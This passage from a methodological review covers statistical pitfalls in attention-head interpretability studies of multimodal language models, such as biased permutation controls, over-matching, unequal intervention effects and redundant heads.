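*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which the formula is exact. For draws like these, the main condition is that the discovered set and the controls would come from the same distribution if the claim were false. Most of these studies break this condition by excluding the discovered heads from the controls. Suppose only one of the 1,150 or so heads in Qwen3-VL-8B matters. A random set of 100 heads would include it about 9% of the time, and controls that exclude that set would then never include it. The set would beat every control whether there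 were 20 or 250, so a test with 250 controls would give a p of 0.004 by chance about 9% of the time. This problem seems small for Kadir and Sonntag's strongest sets, because random subsets of 9 to 29 heads, taken from the heads that different question-token scores had in common, had no detectable effect. A single decisive head would probably have appeared in some of those subsets.

### What matching can hide

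Matching on a feature removes that feature from the comparison, even if it is part of the explanation. If training made a head important partly by giving it a large output projection, a control with an equally large one will hide this. The ratio of 1.2 in *Borrowed Geometry* therefore means that heads with similar output projections matter about as much as the tested head, which may still be important. Matching by layer can hide the role of depth in the same way, because if every head in a layer is essential, none will stand out from its neighbours.

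A random control can also share the property being tested. Das asked whether the heads an audio model shares with its text-only parent are the ones that matter for steering. In Ultravox, 71 of the 100 selected heads were shared, and they steered successfully in 95.0% of trials. Random sets of 71 from the same 100 reached 91.7%. But only 29 of the 100 heads were not shared, so every random set contained at least 42 shared heads. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that sharing is irrelevant.

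The same intervention may also disturb the selected heads and their controls by different amounts. For each head, Das identified the smallest group of tokens that received 80% of its attention. A fixed change to the scores took at least a tenth of the attention away from this group in 76% of cases for the selected heads and 55% for a layer-matched set. Zhang found a related problem in the shape task, where blocking attention between the images pushed the length of the residual stream outside its normal range in 49% of examples. Accuracy fell by 17.4 points overall, but by only 3.1 points in the examples that stayed within the range. Spreading the attention evenly kept nearly all examples within the range, and accuracy among those fell by 18.0 points.

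Matching can't reveal heads that substitute for each other either. Huang removed heads one at a time and averaged the effects, so two heads that do the same job could both look unimportant, in the selected set or in the controls. Detecting them requires comparing the effects of removing heads jointly and separately, as with the bands of heads in LLaVA-OneVision.
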